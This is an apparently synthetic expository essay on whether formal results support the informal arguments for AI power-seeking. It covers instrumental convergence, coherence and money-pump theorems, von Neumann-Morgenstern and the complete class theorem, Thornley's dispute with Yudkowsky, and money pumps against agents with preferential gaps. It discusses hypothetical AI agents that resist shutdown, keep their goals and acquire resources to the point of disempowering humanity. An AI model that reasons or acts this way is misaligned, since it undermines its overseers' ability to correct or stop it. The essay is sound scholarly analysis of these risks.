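# Whether formal results support the informal arguments about AI agency and power-seeking

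## The informal arguments and what a theorem would have to add

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. It usually appears alongside the claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will behave as if it were maximizing a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. Together, the two claims suggest that such a system would choose whatever action best serves its goal, and that more control over its surroundings would help it achieve almost any goal. Much of the worry that AI systems could one day disempower humanity starts from these claims.

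Both claims began as prose arguments. Researchers have since offered three families of mathematical results to support them. Money-pump and coherence theorems concern agents whose preferences lead them into losing trades. Power-seeking theorems concern which actions are best for most goals in a simple model of an environment. Selection theorems concern the structure a system must have if some process selected it for performing well. People disagree about how much these results help the informal case.

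### Utility functions and policies

Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples and a plum at half an apple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses these prices in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay from 2017, to introduce expected utility: the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Someone offers Alice a gamble. She hands over one apple and the other person flips a fair coin; heads gets her an orange, tails three plums. The expected utility of accepting is

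$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 1.75,$$

against 1 for keeping the apple, so an expected utility maximizer accepts. In this case Alice does better whichever way the coin lands. Refusing is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that is worse, by her own preferences, than another she could have taken. If tails pays only one plum, that easy verdict disappears, because tails now leaves her worse off than before. With probability $p$ of heads the gamble is worth $2p + 0.5(1-p)$, which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above one third. Alice now needs a probability as well as a set of prices.

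Doubling all of Alice's utilities would change none of her choices, so the size of the numbers means nothing by itself. She also doesn't need to have any numbers in her head. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible, accepting every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejecting every option above 600,000, with no options in between. That behaviour fits a price of 510,000 dollars per life as well as it fits 590,000, and the administrator may find the idea of putting a price on a life repugnant. When theorists write that an agent acts "as if" it maximizes expected utility, they mean that its choices fit numbers in this way, which is a weaker claim than saying it has a goal represented inside it.

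For behaviour that unfolds over time, the power-seeking theorems use a Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function attaches a number $R(s)$ to each state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and the value of a policy from a starting state $s_0$ is its expected total reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

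$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. This is expected utility maximization again, where the utility of a whole history is its discounted reward.

The discount rate can change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can move to a state with reward 1 and stay there forever, or move to a state with reward 5 and then receive 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first move is worth 9 and the second 4.5 (leaving out the reward at the start, which is the same for both), so the first is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they are worth 1 and 2.5, so the second is optimal.

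### Why capable systems might look like utility maximizers

The first informal argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), which appeared in print the following year. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript of the conference presentation, gives the steps more plainly. Omohundro defines an intelligent system, whatever its architecture, as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because a change that subtly altered its goal would do damage for just as long. So it needs to make its goal explicit. If it has several conflicting goals, as in Omohundro's example of a robot that must divide its time between chess and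 checkers, it also needs some way to weigh them, which a utility function provides.

Omohundro then appeals to what he calls the expected utility theorem. As he states it, others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some probabilities that it updates correctly on evidence. An exploited agent loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His simplest case is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Economic competition and natural selection act against such flaws only when a competitor is currently exploiting them. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible vulnerability and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

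The argument assumes a goal from the first step, in its definition, and adds that the goal takes the form of a consistent ranking of outcomes and gambles. It does not show that a particular AI system has goals at all. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, lists the assumption that AI systems will have goals as one that needs more scrutiny. It cites Eric Drexler, who has argued that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.

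Yudkowsky's version is more guarded. His article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, starts from the same kind of circle, in which a passenger takes three taxi rides at 50 dollars each and ends up back in Berkeley, 150 dollars poorer. He argues that strong and general optimization should remove such behaviour, whether it comes from programmers, a training process that rewards success, or the system's changes to itself. None of these has to aim at rationality as such, as long as particular losses count as losses. A real agent has limited computing power and cannot be perfectly coherent, but if a human could predict an incoherence in advance and it did real damage, a more capable agent could also easily find and fix it. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not expect to be able to predict a specific incoherence in a highly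 optimized agent.

That is a claim about how the agent looks to human observers, and Yudkowsky lists several ways it could fail. Some inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so there would be no pressure against them. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware while preventing it from modifying itself. He also flags the argument's last step, from "nobody can predict a particular incoherence" to "reason about the agent as if it were coherent", as an assumption. He knows of no relevant case where it fails, but he does not prove it.

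### Instrumental convergence and the three claims inside it

The second argument is less technical. Omohundro's example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so actions that allow a shutdown score very badly by its own standard. More energy, matter and time would let it play more or better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. The same holds for almost any other goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and argues that they will be present in a system of any design unless its builders explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from his website, derives these drives from the first argument by reasoning that a rational system maximizes expected utility and, to do so, develops subgoals concerning resources.

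The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain things make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across a wide range of goals and circumstances, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. If final goals are that unpredictable, the means common to many of them are one of the few things left to predict.

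Bostrom attaches conditions to his reasons that summaries of the paper often omit. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives and keeps the goal. For software, Bostrom ranks keeping the goal above survival, because a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. Yet an agent might change its own goal on purpose, for instance to become a partner that others can trust. Bostrom's discussion of cognitive enhancement also weakens part of the first argument. Incoherent beliefs can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but an agent that doesn't expect anyone to offer such bets, or simply declines to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are. Bostrom can therefore defend instrumental convergence while denying that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency.

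Bostrom's strongest claim, about unlimited resources, concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that lets it expand easily. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare matter to recheck the count, provided no alternative had higher expected utility. He allows that expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if the agent lacks such technology or has competitors of similar strength.

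A good deal hangs on the word "implying". David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence joins, and adds a third that arguments for catastrophe need:

- The usefulness claim: power, survival and the like would help achieve most goals. (Thorstad's label is Goal Realization.)
- The pursuit claim: most capable agents will in fact pursue these things, given the costs and the alternatives. (Goal Pursuit.)
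- The catastrophic pursuit claim: they will pursue them to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently disempower humanity. (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses himself as an example of how something can be useful to an agent who is unlikely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. In terms of expected utility, suppose the fortune is worth 100 units and the effort has a disutility of $c$. Trying is better than not trying only if the probability of success is greater than $c/100$, so if $c$ is above 100, trying is a bad plan even with success guaranteed. The claim that wealth would be useful implies only that the fortune's value is positive. Gallow argues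 that the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power blurs the same distinction, since it can mean that having power would be good for the AI or that seeking power would be rational for it.

A natural reply is that a superintelligence could get money or computing power at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave those desires open.

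Thorstad's example is about how far someone will go to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid each month, far fewer would commit serious crimes for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

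The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples that count against doing what would be useful. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine has none, so usefulness is a much better guide to what it would pursue. But even an agent without scruples may have reason not to acquire resources. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible; stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. How far the pursuit claim holds therefore depends on the goals and situations of AI systems, which the usefulness claim does not address.

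### What a theorem would have to add

People wanted theorems because readers disagreed so sharply about the informal arguments. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes the earlier arguments as purely philosophical, obvious to some readers and preposterous to others. Marvin Minsky had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Mark Waser had replied that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses another objection, that such fears merely project human instincts onto machines. A proof that power-seeking follows from the structure of an environment would answer that objection directly.

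Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model illustrates how formal work can make an argument's conditions explicit, so that a critic can dispute them one at a time. They say that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. Resources are anything that widens the set of actions open to the agent. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, such as the one where humans live, and can act there in a way that yields new resources, never shrinks its existing stock, and uses only resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle. The first lemma is that adding this activity to a plan that gathers nothing in the region leaves the agent no worse off, so its indifference gives it no reason to leave the region alone. For the agent to be strictly better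 off, the new resources must also make a better action possible in another region.

Four questions apply to this result and to every other theorem that people cite for the informal arguments.

1. Are its assumptions true of the AI systems at issue? Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that finds the best of all feasible strategies, in a world of independent regions, and they concede that the independence is not entirely realistic.
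2. Do its formal terms match the informal ones? In their model extra resources never hurt. Outside it, as Gallow points out, a longer menu of options takes longer to think through and may provoke resentment from those with shorter ones. There is an opposite danger as well, which is to define "power" as the ability to achieve one's ends without cost. The usefulness claim then becomes true by definition, but in that sense, Gallow remarks, cost-free birthday candles are useful too.
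3. Is its conclusion strong enough? A proof of the usefulness claim can be entirely correct and still leave the catastrophic pursuit claim without support.
4. Does it predict behaviour? Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies and leave the step to learned, real-world policies for future work. A theorem about most possible goals also covers a great many goals that no developer would ever train into a system. What counts, as Bales and colleagues put it, is whether the subgoals serve the goals that future systems actually have.

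The informal claim may be true even if a theorem fails on any of these points. Thorstad, who rejects the leading arguments for catastrophic pursuit, concludes only that they do not establish it. It is also possible to argue for power-seeking without a theorem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization. He argues instead that a system that plans using an accurate model of the world will tend to notice when control over money or computers would serve its objectives. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although they got no direct reward for touching them. The simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning to ascribe to the agents, but the observation does not depend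 on any proof. However, a reader who believes the pursuit claim because of a theorem does have to reconsider if that theorem covers only the usefulness claim.

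## Money pumps and the dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B in exchange for C and a dollar, and finally A in exchange for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, 3 dollars poorer. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than if it had refused them all.

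Omohundro's traveller and Yudkowsky's taxi passenger go round the same circle. The example is so simple that it is easy to overlook what it assumes. For one thing, the agent has to care about which item it holds and not about how it came to hold it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), makes this point with ice cream. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they want flavours, but not if they want that sequence of swaps. (Reinterpreting preferences this freely can make any behaviour look coherent, which is a problem of its own.)

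The pump also works only if the agent is short-sighted. Suppose the agent knows that it will get these three offers and no others. It can then foresee that if it trades C for B, it will go on to pay for A and end up where it started, 3 dollars poorer. Because it prefers C to A, even at the price of a dollar, it makes the first trade and then stops. Its preferences are still circular, but this pump no longer works on it.

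Philosophers have devised other money pumps that work against an agent with circular preferences even if it looks ahead. The agent can escape those too by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But Thornley, following the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, notes that the agent will then have to choose, at some point, something it likes less than another available option. That makes the case against circular preferences fairly strong. An agent without circular preferences may still be far from maximizing expected utility, though, and people usually cite a theorem to justify the remaining steps of the argument.

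### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

The best-known candidate is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write $X \succsim Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$. It strictly prefers $X$, written $X \succ Y$, if $X \succsim Y$ but not $Y \succsim X$, and it is indifferent if both hold. There are four axioms, each of which has to hold for all lotteries $X$, $Y$ and $Z$:

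- Completeness: $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$. The agent prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides doesn't reverse a preference.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

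The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_X[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Y[u].$$

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance $p$ of the best outcome and $1-p$ of the worst. For example, if the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has utility 0.7. By independence, a coin flip between B and the worst outcome is then as good as a 35% chance of the best, so its utility is 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0.

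This construction needs completeness to find $p$. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer B when $p$ is 0.5 and the lottery when $p$ is 0.9, but have neither a preference nor indifference between them when $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. Then no single value of $p$ marks the point where the agent is indifferent. Completeness is also necessary because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent whose preferences match a single set of numbers can always compare its options.

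Applied to the agent with circular preferences, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents those preferences. It involves no trades or losses. The 3-dollar loss came from the money pump, a separate argument. To conclude that an agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, one would need a similar argument against every way of violating any of the four axioms.

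### Yudkowsky's case that incoherence costs something

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is the fullest attempt in the AI safety literature to show that such arguments exist. Yudkowsky takes one departure from expected utility at a time and looks for the loss it causes, rather than starting from the axioms and asking the reader to find them plausible.

Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate fits all her trades. Yudkowsky's general claim is that if no set of relative prices fits Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to get more of some fruit and no less of any other. We can tell she did badly without knowing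 what an orange is worth, as long as she prefers more of each fruit to less.

Probabilities get the same treatment. Suppose someone weighs outcomes by how likely they think them, and gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Offer them 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for 1 apple. They value the offer at

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$$

apples, accept it, and lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands. If their weights for all the possible outcomes add up to only 0.9, they will refuse to swap 1 apple for a guaranteed 1.1, since they value that at 0.99. So the weights have to add up to exactly 1.

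The most interesting case is an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars (gamble 1A) to a 90% chance of 5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of 1 million (2A). With the utility of winning nothing set to 0, those two preferences require

$$u(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{M}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,u(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,u(1\text{M}).$$

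Doubling both sides of the right inequality gives $0.9\,u(5\text{M}) > u(1\text{M})$, which contradicts the left one. The preferences violate independence, because 2A and 2B are 1A and 1B, each mixed with a 50% chance of getting nothing.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to A. Someone will then flip a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails means playing 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, the choice is in effect between 2A and 2B, so a person with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain million from 1A and pay another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, they would have had more money if they had left the switch alone. Someone who saw the second offer coming would keep both pennies, because they would know they were going to reverse the first change. But they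 would then be stuck with 2A when they would rather have committed to 2B, so looking ahead doesn't remove the problem.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For an actual theorem, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. Much of his confidence comes from many different results that seem to lead to the same conclusion. He writes that expected utility has a few academic rivals, but none with a comparable family of theorems behind it. Yet he also states without hedging that not being viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated ...".

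The demonstrations also depend on one another. The 60/70 example takes it as established that the person multiplies utilities by weights of some kind, and shows only what those weights must add up to. None of the examples involves an agent that can't compare two of its options. Critics of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms have often heard that they are attacking the wrong theorem. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in a comment nominating Yudkowsky's essay for the forum LessWrong's annual review of posts, complained that most objectors had addressed only the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and did not know about the others, such as the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem.

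### Thornley's objection

Thornley did look at the others. His post begins by setting out the argument he thinks people have in mind:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So a utility function will represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

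He uses the name "coherence theorem" only for theorems of the kind described in premise 1, and he argues that none exist. The claim he denies is weak, since it requires only that each agent that doesn't maximize expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He isn't making the separate objection that such a situation might never come up.

Several of the cited theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are representation theorems, which derive a utility function from axioms about preferences. Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. In the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, the agent ranks propositions that might turn out true. Neither theorem involves dominated strategies, and both assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is part of what the coherence argument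 needed to prove.

Cox's theorem and the Dutch book results concern beliefs. Cox showed that degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms have the structure of probabilities. His theorem involves neither losses nor preferences, whereas Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one that pays 1 dollar if it lands tails. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets and make 30 cents for certain. In general, an agent will accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, and a similar result covers how it should update them. Yudkowsky points out that this argument assumes a person who will buy and sell bets at the same price, and he treats it as shorthand for a longer story about apples. These results don't constrain preferences,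 so someone with flawless probabilities could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The complete class theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations, comes much closer. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether it will rain, and each policy is written as a pair of utilities, first in rain and then in sunshine. The available policies give (10, 0), (0, 10) and a cautious (4, 4). Tossing a coin to decide between the first two gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than the cautious policy in both rain and sunshine and so dominates it. The cautious policy is also not the best choice for any probability of rain. If rain has probability $p$, the alternatives are worth $10p$ and $10(1-p)$, and one of those is always at least 5. If the cautious policy gave (6, 6) instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best policy for any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. According to the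 theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero.

Thornley accepts that this proof connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but he objects to its starting assumption. The pairs are pairs of utilities, so the agent must already have a consistent way to rank everything that could happen in each kind of weather. In a comment, he explains why the proof fails without such a ranking. If preferences are incomplete, no single utility function represents them, so the policies can't be represented as lists of numbers. The proof then can't separate the agent's policy from everything that would dominate it, and that step is needed to derive the probabilities.

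The post also discusses two attempts to derive the axioms from the threat of loss. Thornley traces the claim in AI safety to another 2007 text by Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which purports to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. He finds that it overlooks completeness and continuity, and that for risky choices it relies on an economics paper that assumes every axiom except independence. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is far more careful and gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, not about what AI systems will do, and the pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Money-pump arguments also aren't theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent will behave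 when offered trades.

### The argument over the name

Many replies were about the title. One commenter called it "just straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems are real and plainly relevant to whether agents are coherent. By the same method, the commenter said, one could write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", define the term so that nothing met the definition, and accuse everyone in the field of an error. Another preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem links the absence of a self-defeating behaviour to a coherence property.

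The looser usage has good precedent. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* applies the term to two classes of result. Results in the first class show that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if its behaviour doesn't fit a consistent ordering. Results in the second show that if an agent's decisions or beliefs already have certain coherent properties, they map onto some mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly belongs in the second class. Anyone who uses the term as Arbital does can therefore reject the claim in Thornley's title and still accept everything he wrote about the individual theorems.

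Thornley answered that people may use the name as they like, but premise 1 is still false. The looser formula also faces a dilemma. If X is "paying to go in a circle" and Y is "having preferences without circles", the result is true but much too weak to yield expected utility. If Y is instead "maximizing expected utility", the result is strong enough, but no theorem supports it unless the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. One commenter objected that a definition shouldn't have the validity of later arguments built into it. That is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't support premise 1.

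A better objection is that Thornley was attacking a claim nobody held. The commenter with the voting analogy was confident that hardly any of the people Thornley quoted believed it. They said it is trivially easy to imagine a very powerful AI that is perfectly coherent except about one tiny matter that never comes up. But that AI would still lose out if the matter did come up, and Thornley's point is that some agents that don't maximize expected utility need not lose out in any situation. The quotations he collected also show that people had written the claim. Yudkowsky stated it without hedging, and Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) says that, according to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will make strictly worse choices by its own lights, at least in some situations. Grace adds that these situations may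 never arise, but even with that caveat, Thornley says no theorem establishes the claim.

### Whether money pumps can fill the gap

Yudkowsky replied on substance in the comments, arguing that if Wald's complete class theorem needs complete and transitive preferences, money pumps can supply them. For transitivity, he described an agent that loses pennies by trading around a circle of A, B and C. For completeness, he would take any two goods the agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump, since an agent with no preference either way would presumably not object. He concluded that these arguments and Wald's theorem together made at least one coherence theorem, and he declared Thornley's thesis refuted.

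Thornley disputed the claims about both completeness and transitivity. He argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a simple policy that protects it from every such pump. On transitivity, he said that Yudkowsky had proved only that circular preferences can be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C also violates transitivity, yet it has no circle of strict preferences for a trader to exploit.

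A commenter showed how to pump that agent anyway. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and pays another dollar for A. Since it is indifferent between A and C, it then accepts a dollar to go back to C, which leaves it where it started but a dollar poorer. Thornley conceded the case, but replied that an agent can also violate transitivity by preferring A to B and B to C while having a preferential gap between A and C. This means that it neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent between them, so adding a dollar to one need not make the agent choose it.

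Another commenter objected to that version with an example in which the agent chooses freely between A and C and, because of the gap, sometimes takes C. If it then pays a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, it ends up 2 pennies worse off than if it had taken A at once. Thornley answered that an agent which knew those offers were coming would recognize that it was choosing between A and A minus 2 pennies, and would take A. The commenter then added a charge of 1 penny for taking A at the start. The agent now pays it, because losing 1 penny is better than losing 2. But when A is free and no later trades are on offer, the same agent sometimes picks C. The agent is therefore paying a penny to avoid offers that it would willingly accept.

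Thornley agreed that this looks irrational but maintained that it isn't a dominated strategy, since the agent never ends up with an outcome that it likes less than another it could have had. The commenter thought it was close enough to being dominated to keep the axiom. Thornley also became less sure of his assumption that the agent knows all its future trades. He thought it may be the right assumption for a philosopher asking what rationality requires, but was less sure that it is right for predicting what AI systems will do. If they don't know their future trades, the pump with the 2 pennies seems to work, and there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. He made no such concession about completeness, the post's main target.

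Yudkowsky also replied by asking for a concrete agent. He wrote that, in the limit, one could point at a rock and say the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences, and he asked why Thornley's counterexamples were any better. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong limit, since one can treat it as indifferent between everything, and universal indifference is complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do, input by input, and added that an agent can also follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money. He has a point, since someone who won't sell an orange for 3 apples or buy one for 1 apple passes up 2 free apples whenever both offers are open. But this shows only that an agent with gaps can handle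 them badly. When other commenters asked how the agent in Thornley's example was dominated, nobody produced a set of trades in which it had to lose.

In a follow-up about a year later, Thornley claimed that nobody had disputed his denial of premise 1, even though Yudkowsky's comment had set out to dispute it. His answer to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is better. Both agree that the complete class theorem supports premise 1 for any agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, but Shah thought that leaving out this condition was a benign error. Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a major part of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish, so a theorem that assumes them gives no reason to expect them.

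Thornley seems to be right on the narrow question, and the remaining disagreement is about how much the theorems suggest beyond what they prove. One commenter argued that expected utility maximizers may be a simple and natural kind of agent. If one is given a preferential gap about something trivial, it no longer counts as an expected utility maximizer, but it behaves almost exactly as before. A search for powerful agents might therefore well produce something very close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley thought this could well be true, but added that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps might behave quite differently from an expected utility maximizer.

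He mainly wanted to reject the claim that if developers built a powerful agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, the threat of dominated strategies would push it to start doing so. This matters to him because he thinks developers might use incomplete preferences to train agents that let people shut them down, and that researchers had ignored the idea because they believed coherence arguments ruled it out. In the follow-up, he cautions that AI systems trained in the ordinary way might still turn out to maximize expected utility for some other reason, and that systems that don't could still be dangerous.

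## Whether agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited

Much of the dispute over money pumps is about completeness, which Gustafsson assumes in his pumps for the other three axioms. A convincing money pump against preferential gaps would therefore repair much of the coherence argument.

Completeness is also the axiom theorists have found hardest to accept. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, both as a description of people's preferences and as a standard for them. A psychology article, *Choices without preferences* (2025), rejects it on the same two grounds.

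An agent that sometimes picks one of two options and sometimes the other may be indifferent between them, or it may have a gap in its preferences. Thornley distinguishes the two by improving one option slightly, which always ends indifference but may leave a gap in place. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will take whichever pot we add a bill to, every time. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. Arbitrary choices therefore don't show that an agent's preferences are complete, and it takes a further argument to show that capable agents won't have gaps.

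### The egg and the album

The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A−) and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It owns the egg and knows that it will be able to swap the egg for the album and, if it does, to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. Its preferences don't rule out either swap. If it makes both, it has paid a dollar to get its own egg back. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each choice would make both swaps a quarter of the time.

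The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Its weakness is that the agent can avoid losing by keeping the egg or stopping at the album, and neither choice goes against its preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson tries to answer this objection by asking which of the two swaps is the mistake.

Gustafsson argues that the mistake can't be swapping the album for A−. By then the agent can no longer keep A, and its earlier chance to do so is a sunk cost. Only the options still ahead should matter, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. But making both swaps is irrational, so unless the agent's preferences are themselves at fault, the mistake must be giving up the egg. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up the egg is a mistake even for an agent that goes on to keep the album. As a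 precaution, a rational agent with gaps in its preferences should refuse a trade if refusing guarantees it something and accepting might leave it with a slightly worse version of that thing but can't leave it with anything it likes more.

Precaution protects the agent from Chang's pump, so Gustafsson builds another that turns precaution against it. The agent again owns the egg. It knows it will get the following offers in order, and that accepting any of them ends the sequence:

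1. the egg less 1 dollar
2. the egg less 2 dollars
3. the album
4. the album less 1 dollar

If it refuses all four, it keeps the egg. We can work out what it will do by starting from the last offer. At offer 4 it has a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar, so it might choose either. At offer 3 it can have the album for certain, or refuse and risk getting the album less a dollar, with no chance of anything it prefers to the album. Precaution requires it to accept. So at offer 2 it is choosing between the egg less 2 dollars and the album. It has a gap there too, so it might choose either. At offer 1 it can have the egg less 1 dollar, or refuse and end up with the egg less 2 dollars or the album. The egg less 2 dollars is worse than the egg less 1 dollar, and the album isn't better, so precaution requires it to accept. It has then paid a dollar for an egg it already owned, and this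 time precaution required every step that led to the loss. If the gap is wide enough, a trader could repeat the scheme until the agent would pay a large sum to be left alone.

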